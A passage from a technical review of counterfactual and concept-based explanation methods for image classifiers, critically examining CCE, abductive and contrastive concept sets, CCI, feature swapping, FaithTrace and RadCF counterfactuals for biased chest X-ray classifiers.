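is the image's distance from the boundary. It is positive if the image falls on the snow side, and CCE treats it as the amount of snow in the picture.

The team began with 170 concepts, including objects, places, textures and image qualities such as blur. They kept the 168 whose boundaries sorted new images with at least 70% accuracy and dropped "awning" and "mouse". "Polka dots" reached 100% and "snow" 84%. The concept images don't have to come from the classifier's training data, which an investigator may not have.

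### Searching for a correction

CCE gives each concept a score $w_i$ and looks for the scores that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\Big(y,\;t\big(b(x)+\sum_i w_i\,d_i^{\max}c_i\big)\Big)+\alpha\|w\|_1+\beta\|w\|_2$$

Here $t$ is the rest of the network, which turns activations into class probabilities, and $y$ is the correct label. The first term is low when the network gives $y$ a high probability. The other two terms are size penalties like CEM's. The number $d_i^{\max}$ is the largest amount of concept $i$ in any training image, so a score of 1 for snow adds as much snow as the snowiest training image contains.

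Two rules keep the changes sensible. CCE may not add a concept that the image already has or remove one that it lacks, and it may not push a concept beyond the range in the training images:

$$0\le w_i\le\frac{d_i^{\max}-m_i}{d_i^{\max}}\;\text{ if }m_i<0,\qquad \frac{d_i^{\min}-m_i}{d_i^{\max}}\le w_i\le 0\;\text{ if }m_i>0$$

(The paper divides the lower limit by $d_i^{\min}$. That number is normally negative, so the printed limit would be positive and would rule out every removal.)

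The search uses gradient descent. After each step, it moves any score outside its limits back to the nearest limit. The search takes less than 0.3 seconds per image. The penalties favour short explanations but do not guarantee the smallest possible set of concepts. The published algorithm also does not check that the label has changed.

### A zebra labelled as a crocodile

In the slides for their conference talk, Abid and colleagues show an image of a zebra that a classifier labelled "African crocodile" with 78% probability. CCE gives "field" a score of +0.43 and "water" a score of −0.79.

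The positive score for "field" means that the picture had too little field, and that adding 43% of the largest amount in the training images would make "zebra" more likely. The negative score for "water" means that there was too much water. Under the default rules, "field" can have a positive score only if the picture fell on the "no field" side of that concept's boundary, and "water" can have a negative score only if the picture fell on the "water" side of its boundary. The missing field therefore acts as a pertinent negative, but the whole change is a counterfactual of the broader kind because it also removes water.

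The scores measure the size of each change, not the importance of each concept, because a small change in one direction can affect the label more than a large change in another. The slides suggest training on zebras in more varied surroundings and processing the background more carefully. Both remedies are based on the assumption that the background caused the error.

### Twenty networks with a planted background

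To test CCE against known answers, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants, with 750 images for each network. In each training set, one animal appeared only with a particular spurious feature. In one set, for example, every picture of a dog contained snow. The team then took 50 misclassified images of that animal without the feature and counted how often the feature was among CCE's top three concepts.

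| Method | Feature in top three | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| CCE on networks without a planted feature | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| TCAV's sensitivity score for single images | 0.3% | 76.5 |

CoCoX is an earlier method that also changes concepts to correct a prediction. Its code had not been released, so the team wrote their own version and changed parts of it.

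The success rate is high, but the test was easier than it sounds. The team trained only the final layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations. Adding a vector $v$ to the activations then changes the gap between the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$ by

$$(W_y-W_j)\cdot v$$

where $W_y$ and $W_j$ are the two classes' weights. The image does not appear in this expression. Two dogs that the network mistook for cats will therefore get similar explanations, apart from the limits on each score, so the 50 errors are no more independent than the ten brain scans were. It also makes the last row of the table surprising, because the sensitivity score depends on the same weights and concept vectors. The paper's only comment is that this score is meant for whole classes rather than single images.

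Training only the final layer also left the concept vectors intact. If a network learns all its layers from pictures where dogs and snow always appear together, it may never represent the two separately. This test does not cover that case.

The networks without a planted feature show how often CCE raises a false alarm. In 17 of the 20 scenarios it never did. In the other three, it ranked water among the top three concepts for 66% of the misclassified birds, a horse for 50% of the dogs and a cabinet for 18% of the cats. The average over all 20 scenarios is 6.7%, not the 4% in the paper's summary. Birds may appear with water even in an ordinary sample, in which case the water alarms were partly justified.

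CCE also coped with weaker biases. It found the feature in most scenarios once about 20% of the animal's training images contained it.

### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

For the first medical application, Abid and colleagues trained a network to recognise 114 skin conditions and added eight concepts to the list, among them blur, skin hair and dark skin. Of the training images of allergic contact dermatitis, 259 showed the lightest skin types, 137 intermediate ones and only 24 dark skin. The network misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them "dark skin" was among the three most negative scores. (The counts are puzzling, since a random 80/20 split would leave about six such images for testing.)

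The explanation points towards a real imbalance in the data. However, the network was only 20% accurate overall, so it presumably misclassified many images of light skin too. The paper does not report the network's accuracy on this condition by skin type, which would show whether dark skin made errors more likely.

The second application was a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. It had learned from frontal images at one hospital, and the team tested it on images from another that also took X-rays from the side. They selected 150 side views that the network had misclassified, and "lateral view" had the most negative score in all 150. The paper describes only six concepts for this task. Because every selected image was a side view, misclassified frontal images would have made a useful comparison.

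One dermatologist and one cardiologist reviewed the explanations. The dermatologist confirmed that the suggested causes, such as blur or too much hair, could plausibly make an image difficult, and the X-ray result matched what a cardiologist would expect. The paper does not state how many explanations each saw or rejected. As with the invoices, their approval is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

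### From a correcting change to a cause

The 20 networks allow a check on the step from "changing this concept corrects the error" to "this concept caused the error". Abid and colleagues also measured each network's accuracy on 50 images with the planted feature and 50 without it. The network that had seen elephants only with buildings misclassified 28% of the images without a building, but also 18% of those with one. If the images were otherwise similar and a building never made an elephant harder to recognise, the missing building accounts for

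$$\frac{28-18}{28}\approx 36\%$$

of the errors on images without one. CCE put "building" in the top three for 100% of them. For dogs and snow, the same calculation gives 73%, again against 100%. Across all 20 networks, the average error rates were 49.6% without the feature and 18.1% with it, so the missing feature accounts for about 64% of the errors, while CCE listed it for 95%.

CCE therefore seems to list the feature for many errors that would have happened anyway. Its objective makes this likely, because if a network treats snow as strong evidence for "dog", adding snow can correct errors that had nothing to do with snow. The score is good evidence that the network responds to snow, but much weaker evidence about why it got this particular dog wrong.

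A classifier can also be right to respond to the correcting concept. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) applied CCE to a skin-cancer classifier using 22 concepts that dermatologists had labelled. The classifier had called one cancer benign. CCE found that adding ulceration, fragile tissue or telangiectasia (small visible blood vessels) would correct the prediction, and all three are real signs of cancer. The explanation shows that the classifier would have recognised a more typical cancer, but it doesn't show what the classifier overlooked in this one.

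### Correlated concepts

A concept vector can also represent more than the concept it is named after. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) used CCE to explain why a green apple was not classified as a strawberry. CCE gave "grass" a large negative score, although the picture contained no grass. Most example images of grass are green, so the "grass" vector apparently also represented the colour green. The rule against removing absent concepts does not prevent this error, because CCE uses the same vector to decide whether grass is present.

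In *Explaining Explainability*, a study of concept vectors, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this error under controlled conditions. They trained a network to find striped triangles in a dataset where triangles were the only red shapes. When tested with TCAV, the network appeared sensitive to red as well as to stripes and triangles. But it made no errors on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red.

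More recently, in *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) pasted a microscope lens into skin images and tested a network whose training images contained no lens. Two methods based on concept vectors still gave the lens a high importance score, while the paper's own method, ICON, gave it less than 1%. ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome, and it assigns shared variation to the strongest contributor. That rule reduces false alarms, but it cannot show which of two concepts the network uses if they always occur together. Rane and colleagues did not test CCE, which also takes the network's output into account.

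CCE's results also depend on which example images represent each concept. Kim and colleagues drew two random sets of 30 images per concept from the CCE collection. The two vectors for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction, and CCE ranked the concepts very differently with the two sets. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison images, so going from 30 to 100 would remove about 70% of that variance. But the skin concepts in the CCE study had only 25 pairs of images each, and "skin hair" had 10.

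Abid and colleagues acknowledge that CCE sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan" for skin images, perhaps because these vectors resemble some skin texture. They reply that users can easily discard such suggestions. That works for "ashcan", but users would keep a wrong suggestion that sounds reasonable, such as "dark skin".

### Concepts missing from the list

CCE's explanations can contain only concepts on its list, just as CEM-MAF's are limited to its attribute list. Abid and colleagues tested this limit by deleting the planted feature from the list and repeating the search. They report that the remaining concepts usually hint at the missing one. For dogs and beds, the top five were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, which is a good hint. For dogs and snow, they were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight, which would probably lead someone who did not already know the answer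 to suspect roads.

The team recommends consulting experts when building the list, but expert concepts can be harder to learn. When Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for skin images, those for medical signs were 60–75% accurate, compared with 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders. CCE's 70% threshold would drop some of the medical signs but keep the artefacts, biasing explanations towards them.

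CCE looks for the best correction using only the concepts on its list, so it does not show when a concept is missing. ICON, by contrast, reports how much of the variation its listed concepts leave unexplained. According to Rane and colleagues, a large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing, or that the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture.

### Activations without an image

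CCE never produces a picture of the corrected zebra, and there may be no picture with those activations. The limits apply to each concept separately, but concept vectors overlap. After the change, the amount of concept $i$ is

$$m_i+w_i\,d_i^{\max}+\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\,d_j^{\max}\,(c_i\cdot c_j)$$

and the limits cover only the first two terms. If the vectors for "bed" and "pillow" point in similar directions, adding both can push each one beyond anything in the training images. The network's answer for such activations may be as uninformative as its answer to an adversarial example.

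A better way to test whether a concept caused an error is to edit the image. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) had proposed explaining a classifier by the causal effect of a concept on its output, because concepts are often confounded. Kim and colleagues ran one such test with CounTEX, their alternative to CCE that derives concept vectors from text descriptions instead of example images. A classifier had mistaken a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. According to CounTEX's explanation, more water and less field would correct the prediction. They replaced the background with water using an image editor, and the classifier then gave the right answer. This is stronger evidence than a change in activations, but it comes from a single image, and the edit changed both concepts at once.

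Abid and colleagues instead started from a cause they controlled. They took 25 pictures of green apples that a network recognised and gradually removed the colour until the network no longer recognised them. On average, CCE's score for "greenness" rose as the colour faded, though a few images did not follow the trend. Nothing else in the pictures had changed, so the team knew that the lost colour had caused the errors.

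## Why a classifier confuses two classes across many images

A CCE explanation covers a single photograph, but a developer whose network mislabels dozens of trucks wants to know what those errors have in common. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for all the explanations of each image in such a group and count the ones that recur. Their definitions come from the formal methods behind rules like "cough, no sputum, no chills" in the flu example.

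### Abductive and contrastive sets

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In the formal literature, "contrastive explanation" can also mean a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change and all the others stay the same. Here, "abductive set" and "contrastive set" refer to these minimal sets, and "contrastive explanation" keeps its broader meaning.

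A pertinent positive (PP), such as cough for the patient with cough and fever, gives a weaker guarantee than an abductive set, because it only has to be enough for the diagnosis when everything else is blank. A contrastive set is broader than a pertinent negative (PN), because it allows symptoms to be removed as well as added.

That patient has three abductive sets (rows) and four contrastive sets (columns). Each cell lists the symptoms that the two sets share.

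| Keep these as they are | Change sputum | Change chills, cough | Change chills, fever | Change cough, fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sputum, chills, cough | sputum | chills, cough | chills | cough |
| sputum, chills, fever | sputum | chills | chills, fever | fever |
| sputum, cough, fever | sputum | cough | fever | cough, fever |

No cell is empty, and this is true for every classifier. If an abductive set and a contrastive set shared no elements, we could change the whole contrastive set while leaving the abductive set fixed, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. The abductive sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive set, and vice versa.

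This duality gives a search procedure. The program picks a minimal set of features that overlaps every contrastive set found so far and tests whether it is sufficient. If it is, removing any unnecessary features turns it into an abductive set. If it isn't, the features outside it must contain a new contrastive set.

### Erasing a concept

Formal methods usually compute such sets for pixels, using logic solvers that scale poorly to large networks. Canizales and colleagues use concepts instead, and the only change they allow is erasing a concept from the network's activations.

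The concept vector for "taxi", for example, is the average of CLIP's encodings of dozens of captions such as "a photo of a taxi". CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. One linear map translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's space and another translates them back. The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between the translated activations and the concept vector, so it can be negative. Erasing the concept sets its strength to zero.

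The team compared three ways of doing this. Their own, Ortho, makes the smallest change that zeroes the erased concepts and leaves the other listed concepts as they were:

$$r=z-CG^{+}(C^\top z-t),\qquad G=C^\top C$$

Here $z$ and $r$ are the original and new activations, the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, $t$ contains the desired strengths, and $G^{+}$ is a generalised inverse, which exists even if some vectors are redundant. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and drops the unwanted terms. LEACE learns a transformation that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

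Let $V$ be the vocabulary, $k$ the original label, $h$ the rest of the network and $z_{-E}$ the activations after erasing the concepts in $E$. An abductive set $A$ and a contrastive set $C$ are then minimal sets with

$$h(z_{-E})=k\;\text{ for every }E\subseteq V\setminus A,\qquad\qquad h(z_{-C})\neq k$$

If only erasure is allowed, the patient with cough and fever in the flu example has two abductive sets, {cough} and {fever}, and one contrastive set, {cough, fever}. Sputum, which was the PN, no longer appears in the explanation because the patient has none to erase. An absent concept can appear only if its strength is negative. For example, "not flight" is an abductive set for 88% of the images that one network correctly labels as cars.

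Checking an abductive set of ten concepts from a vocabulary of 300 would mean testing $2^{290}$ combinations of the other 290. The team therefore assumes monotonicity: restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one. Under this assumption, it is enough to run one test with every concept outside the set erased.

The single-test shortcut can miss an abductive set, as it does for the pneumonia patient, who has sputum and cough. With both symptoms erased, the answer is still pneumonia, so the empty set passes the test as sufficient. But restoring only the cough changes the answer to flu, so the true abductive set is {sputum}, which the PP also missed. For contrastive sets, Canizales and colleagues prove that the single test finds the correct minimal sets even without monotonicity, and here it finds {sputum}.

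They avoid empty explanations by excluding images whose label doesn't change when they erase everything in the vocabulary. Their coverage figures therefore leave out images that the network classifies using something outside the vocabulary.

### Misclassified trucks and lakes

One group consists of images of trucks misclassified by a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into ten classes of animals and objects. The other consists of images of lakes labelled as pasture by a VGG19 network that sorts satellite images into ten types of land. Misclassified groups in the study typically had fewer than 100 images.

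For each group, the team built a histogram of how many images each set is valid for, treating "taxi" and "not taxi" as different. A greedy algorithm then picked the set that covers the most images, then the set that adds the most images not yet covered, and so on.

| | Trucks with another label | Lakes labelled pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the vocabulary | 300 | 200 |
| Most common abductive set | taxi (63%) | fog, smoke, comet, duck (96%) |
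| Most common contrastive set with Ortho | taxi (55%) | sea (100%) |
| Most common contrastive sets with LEACE | civic (75%), taxi (70%) | sea, ocean, smoke, comet, dust (100% each) |

In both groups, there was at least one erasure method for which five or fewer sets covered every image. Sets of one or two concepts generally covered more images than larger sets. When the team mixed images from several groups, each set covered a smaller share of them, which suggests that the common sets are characteristic of their group.

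The truck results make sense. "Civic" and "golf", another common set, presumably refer to the Honda and the Volkswagen. The vocabulary excludes words too close to the class names, so "taxi" may be a substitute for "car". For images that the same network correctly labels as cars, "taxi" alone is sufficient in 86% of cases. The network therefore seems to label these trucks as cars for much the same reasons it recognises actual cars, which suggests a resemblance between the vehicles rather than a spurious background. Running the same count on correctly labelled trucks would show how the misclassified ones differ.

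Canizales and colleagues present the contrastive sets of misclassified images as possible repairs. With LEACE, erasing "civic" changes the label of 75% of the misclassified trucks, but also of 88% of the correctly labelled cars, so applying it to every image would do more harm than good. Ortho gives a better result, since erasing "taxi" changes the label of 55% of the trucks and at most 19% of the cars. However, a contrastive set only has to change the label, so a truck labelled as a car could become a ship. Showing that the erasure repairs the error would require counting how many trucks become "truck".

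The lake results are stranger because erasing "sea" changes the "pasture" label on every lake image, although removing water should hardly make a lake easier to recognise. The new label may be a third class, or the "sea" vector may represent something other than water. Erasing "mosquito" has the same effect on 97% of the lake images, so they may be so close to a decision boundary that almost any disturbance changes their label. Erasing random directions would test this.

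The translation into CLIP's space is another possible cause. When the team translated a VGG19 network's activations into CLIP's space and back without erasing anything, a separate detector's score for "horns" fell from 0.99 to 0.44.

The published lake results also violate the duality. With Ortho, {fog, smoke, comet, duck} counts as abductive for 96% of the lakes and {sea} as contrastive for all of them, yet the two sets share no concept. So for nearly every lake, the label stays "pasture" after erasing everything except those four concepts, but changes after erasing "sea" alone. This contradicts monotonicity, so the four concepts are only a PP made of concepts and do not guarantee the label.

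The team tested monotonicity in two ways. Starting from common abductive sets, they restored ten random concepts, one at a time, and the label stayed the same in 99% of these checks for the lakes and 65% for the trucks. Starting from common contrastive sets, they erased ten more concepts, one at a time. Under monotonicity this should never bring the original label back, but it did in about 20% of these checks for the lakes and 6% for the trucks. The team considers the first set of results good support for the assumption, but about a third of those truck checks failed. The 99% for the lakes is also limited evidence, because those checks covered only activations from which nearly all concepts were still missing, and the second set found more violations for the lakes when most concepts were present.

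### Irrelevant concepts and edited pictures

To find spurious reasoning, the team had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, judge whether each concept was relevant to the classes. The explanations tended to contain relevant concepts, but a considerable share mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. VGG19 networks did worst, though the team suspects the translation may be the cause rather than the networks. Some common explanations were odd, such as "fairy" and "coal" for farmland.

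These judgements are a poor measure of bias. Canizales and colleagues describe water in pictures of ships as spurious, but their instructions to Gemini give "wet" as an example of a relevant concept for ships. For misclassified images, anything associated with either class counts as relevant, so a typical background of the wrong class would count too.

The word senses also come from CLIP. One explanation for deer is "racks, not industrial". The team infers from this that the vision model may distinguish antlers from storage racks. But ResNet18 was never trained on the word "rack", so the ambiguity exists only in CLIP's vector.

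The team's image-editing experiment provides the strongest evidence against reading these sets as statements about pictures. The team used an image editor to remove the concepts in a contrastive set, such as the sea and the freight around a ship, from correctly classified images of ships, deer, cars and frogs. If the set described the picture, the label should have changed, but it stayed the same in 96% of the edited images. The removed concepts were still positive in the activations, and the team concludes that the network infers them from context. The "sea" vector may instead partly represent ships, much as the "grass" vector in CCE also represented green. In either case, erasing "sea" from the activations is not the same as removing the sea from the picture.

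### Thousands of valid explanations

A single image can have a very large number of valid sets. The table gives the average number per image with Ortho for two of the search programs. One tries every set of up to two concepts, and the other tests each set found for one image on all the other images in the group.

| | Trucks: abductive | Trucks: contrastive | Lakes: abductive | Lakes: contrastive |
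|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of up to two concepts | 614 | 401 | 4 | 465 |
| Sets shared between images | 88 | 46 | 10,234 | 665 |

The programs find such different numbers because neither search is complete, so an image may have still more valid sets.

Each short set is readable on its own. By contrast, *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) gives an example in which the explanation for "bedroom" combines 37 concepts, and warns that such complexity can overwhelm people. But choosing a few short sets from thousands creates the same problem as reporting "flu, because of the cough". With LEACE, "sea", "smoke" and "dust" each cover every lake, so someone who already suspects haze in the satellite images could cite "smoke" and never mention the others.

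The team also split each group at random and compared the five most common sets in the two halves. The sets mostly matched, which shows that the counts are stable across images. A faulty translation into CLIP's space would affect both halves equally, so the match doesn't show that the sets are correct.

The duality suggests that an investigator interested in a particular feature would learn more by checking whether it is in every abductive set. A concept in every abductive set is a contrastive set by itself, as sputum is in the first table. If "smoke" appears in only some of the abductive sets, the network can reach the same label without it.

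### Splitting the gap between two scores

Contrastive concept importance (CCI) gives each concept one score per image, which avoids choosing among sets. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) uses the method to explain the gap between a network's scores for two named classes. CCI breaks each class's activations down into ten recurring directions, and people work out what each direction represents by looking at example crops, so it needs no vocabulary.

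CCI adds up how sensitive the gap is to a concept while all the concepts grow from zero to their actual amounts. If the class scores are weighted sums of the activations, as is usual at the layer that the team used, the result is simply

$$\text{CCI}_i=\underbrace{u_i\,W_a\cdot v_i}_{P_i}\;\underbrace{-\,u_i\,W_b\cdot v_i}_{Q_i}$$

where $u_i$ is the amount of concept $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, and $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the weights of the two classes. $P_i$ is the support for class $a$ and $Q_i$ is the suppression of class $b$. When Abid and colleagues trained only the final layer of their networks, the same difference in weights determined which concepts could correct an error.

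A shared concept raises both classes' scores, so its effects largely cancel in the difference between them. A one-sided concept mainly affects one score, and a directly contrastive concept raises one and lowers the other. For example, a hypothetical concept that adds 3.0 to the "beagle" score and 2.8 to the "English foxhound" score looks important for beagles but contributes only 0.2 to the difference. A concept that adds 0.6 to "beagle" and subtracts 0.4 from "English foxhound" contributes 1.0.

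Visser and colleagues' main example is a ResNet50, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, that often confuses beagles and foxhounds. Of the ten concepts taken from beagle images, number 2 has a strongly negative score, which means it favours "foxhound". Number 9 is important for "beagle" in general but matters much less for this pair, because it also supports "foxhound". When beagles are compared with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with them less often, more of the ten concepts clearly favour "beagle".

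The team suggests that the network confuses beagles and foxhounds because it has fewer ways to tell them apart. This is plausible, but the ten directions are chosen to reconstruct beagle images, not to separate beagles from foxhounds, so the reconstruction could lose a small distinguishing mark even if the network uses it. Comparing the score gap before and after reconstruction would show how much the ten directions leave out.

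Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts moved the gap in the predicted direction more than removing two random ones. The advantage over an ordinary, single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class. This is partly built in, because CCI ranks concepts by their contribution to the same gap. A second test is more informative. For 12 target classes, the team compared the change in the gap with the change in the evidence for a broader group:

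$$S=\frac{\Delta_{\text{pair}}}{\Delta_{\text{pair}}+\Delta_{\text{group}}}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both changed equally. For the beagle and the foxhound, removing the top concepts also considerably affected the evidence for "dog", so $S$ was relatively low. $S$ was generally higher when the rival class was less closely related. This supports the idea that the network's evidence about the two breeds is largely evidence about dogs.

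### Swapping features until the label is right

In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) locate the part of a bird or dog that caused the confusion, which a direction in the activations does not show. They replace pieces of a misclassified image's feature map, the grid of activations at the network's last convolutional layer, with pieces from 20 correctly classified images.

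The saliency partition step decides what to replace by dimming a small area around each grid point in turn and measuring how far the prediction score falls. The program takes the point with the largest fall, looks for a similar feature in the other images that also supports the correct class, and swaps it in. It repeats this until the network gives the correct label, or stops after 100 swaps.

Zhang and colleagues describe the measured fall in the score as an approximate Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution over all combinations of the other features. But they remove each area only from the complete image, which is just one of those combinations. If the head and the wing are each enough to produce the wrong label, dimming either one may barely lower the score, and the method will then underestimate the contribution of both.

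The explanation consists of two maps. The first shows where the swaps reduced the activations, weighted by importance for the original prediction, and the second shows where the swaps increased them. For a cactus wren that the network labelled *Geococcyx* (roadrunner), the first map highlights the head and the second highlights the foot. The team concludes that the head led to the wrong label and the foot was decisive for the right one. They call the regions in the first map "invariant", which is confusing because the formula selects features that the swaps changed.

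The test of the maps started with blurred images and restored their pixels in order of importance. On images of 200 bird species, the method scored 43.0 with a ResNet-50, against 41.3 for the best alternative, FG-CAM. With a VGG-16, FG-CAM was ahead, 39.3 to 34.3. These scores measure how well the maps find pixels that matter to the network, but not whether the maps explain why it repeatedly confuses two classes.

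An explanation of one wren does not establish a pattern, but each explanation takes 5.2 seconds, so one could generate them for every wren that the network labels as a roadrunner. The bird and dog datasets both include the positions of body parts, so a program could count how often the head appears in the first map, much as the histogram counts concepts.

### A jay in the wetlands

Confusion between two classes sometimes comes from the training data. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) describe a jay that a network labelled a little blue heron. Their method, FaithTrace, explained the label with the phrase "wetland habitat". Most training images of little blue herons show the birds in wetlands, and the team concludes that the network relied on a spurious background.

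FaithTrace also translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's space. For a phrase $t$, it finds the direction $\hat v_t$ in which a small step makes the activations $z$ more similar to the phrase, then measures how fast the score $g_c$ of the predicted class rises in that direction:

$$I_c=\nabla_z g_c(z)^\top\hat v_t$$

For the jay, "wetland habitat" scored 0.0589. Two earlier methods chose "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which scored −0.009 and −0.011, so a step towards either phrase would slightly lower the heron score.

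On 100 misclassified images per network, FaithTrace's phrases consistently scored higher than those of the other methods. For a ResNet-50, FaithTrace's top three phrases averaged 0.069, against 0.035 for the best alternative. FaithTrace selects its phrases by this score, so the comparison mainly confirms that the selection works.

The jay photograph's score shows that more "wetland" would make this network more confident of a heron. It does not measure how much wetland the photograph contains, or whether the network would have labelled the bird correctly without it. A language model also writes 100 of the 130 candidate phrases from the name of the predicted class alone, so "wetland habitat" may have been on the list simply because herons live there. FaithTrace uses only the network's score for the heron class. If wetlands also raise its score for the jay class, they are shared evidence in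 CCI's sense and explain less of the confusion.

The link to the training images is still a good lead because anyone with the data can test it. If the background is responsible, the network should label jays as herons more often near water than elsewhere, and should miss more herons on dry land. Yamauchi and colleagues report neither comparison. Moving this jay to a dry background would test whether the background caused this particular error, and retraining with dry-land herons added would test whether the dataset caused it.

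## Medical images with a known amount of bias

Nobody measured how often herons appeared with wetlands in the training photographs of the network that mistook a jay for a heron, so we cannot check the explanation against the strength of the bias. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, at ten levels of dataset bias that they set themselves. They then counted how often a prediction changed when a generator altered only the view from which the X-ray had been taken.

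### The view shortcut

In a PA (posteroanterior) X-ray, the beam passes through the patient from back to front, and the patient usually stands. In an AP (anteroposterior) X-ray, it passes from front to back, and hospitals often use this view when the patient is too ill to stand. Patients with a lot of fluid are less mobile, so they are more often X-rayed lying down, in the AP view, and a classifier can learn to recognise the view instead of the fluid.

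Xing and colleagues created the opposite link by sampling the training images so that an increasing share of the effusion cases had the PA view. The bias level is the intended value of this share, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Bias level | AP images with effusion | PA images with effusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 39.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 81.0% |

At the 0.95 level, the rule "PA means effusion, AP means none" is right for 97% of the 5,904 training images. The 0.50 level still has some bias, since the odds of effusion are twice as high in PA images as in AP images, although Xing and colleagues describe it as having none.

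At each level they used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the patients into five groups, trained a classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the test group. No patient appeared in both the training and test images in any round. The five results give an average and a spread.

The generator, RadCF, makes a counterfactual in three steps. An encoder $E$ compresses the X-ray $x$ into a latent space. A learned process $T^{-1}$ then turns the result into noise $u$, taking into account the recorded view, sex, age and effusion status, written $p$. Finally, the researchers change the view in $p$ to get $\tilde p$ and run everything backwards, ending with a decoder $D$:

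$$u=T^{-1}\big(E(x),p\big),\qquad \tilde x=D\big(T(u,\tilde p)\big)$$

The noise is supposed to hold everything about the patient's image that $p$ does not describe, so reusing it should keep the same chest.

Unlike CEM and MiCE, RadCF does not use the classifier under test. The classifier's prediction is therefore not guaranteed to change, so how often it changes is informative.

That rate rose from 11% at the lowest bias level to 47% at the highest. The rank correlation between bias and rate was 0.94; it would have been 1 if the rate had risen at every step. As a control, Xing and colleagues mirrored, slightly distorted or recoloured the original X-rays without using a generator or changing the view. The rate for these images stayed flat across the ten levels, so the biased classifiers were not simply more sensitive to any alteration.

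Xing and colleagues also argue that ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the shortcut. They measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with effusion above a random one without. On real images it stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 at all ten levels. If the test images had been as biased as the training images, a classifier that looked only at the view would have scored about 0.96 at the highest level. In a second experiment the AUC fell from 0.84 at the lowest level to 0.70 at the highest. The test images were therefore probably less biased than the training images, and ordinary testing did give some warning. But a developer with a single classifier might not recognise 0.70 as a warning, and couldn't tell from the figure that the view was the reason.

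### Training on the counterfactuals

The second experiment tested whether counterfactuals could remove the shortcut. Xing and colleagues added view-flipped copies to the training images, presumably keeping the original effusion labels. They compared this with duplicating the rare combinations of view and effusion, and with ordinary alterations such as cropping and rotation. All three training sets were twice the size of the biased one. These are the results at the 0.95 level:

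| Training images | Predictions changed by a new view | AUC, real images | AUC, counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased set only | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary alterations | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| Counterfactuals added | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 |

The untreated rate was 47% in the first experiment and 59% here, with a standard deviation of 20 points across the five folds. The exact figure at strong bias is therefore unreliable, but the fall to 11.5% is too large to be noise. At the 0.75 level, the rate fell from 25.3% to 10.1%.

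The results on real X-rays are less encouraging. The training sets at 0.50 and 0.95 contained similar numbers of effusion cases (648 and 695), so the bias is the most likely reason the AUC dropped from 0.841 to 0.703. Removing the shortcut should have recovered much of that loss, but with the counterfactuals the AUC only reached 0.712. The counterfactuals also barely reduced the difference in AUC between real AP and PA images, from 0.084 to 0.071, whereas duplicating the rare combinations reduced it to 0.030. These differences are small compared with their spread across folds. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the classifiers stopped responding to the generator's version of a new view, but only weak evidence that they stopped using the view in real X-rays.

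Xing and colleagues recognised that a classifier could do well on the test merely because it had trained on images from the same generator. According to their appendix, they made the training counterfactuals with one version of RadCF and tested with another, although the main text names the same version for both. Only the testing version has an encoder and decoder adapted to the hospital's images. But both versions started from the same pretrained generator and learned from the same collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, so they may generate PA views in the same way. A generator of a different type would have provided a more independent test, and Xing and colleagues had already trained three for other comparisons.

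### Squares and tissue slides

In the X-ray audit, the researchers chose which suspected shortcut to test, so they could specify what the generator should change. Bender and colleagues tested whether an explainer would find a shortcut that nobody had specified. In one test, the network used the background to classify the brightness of their synthetic squares.

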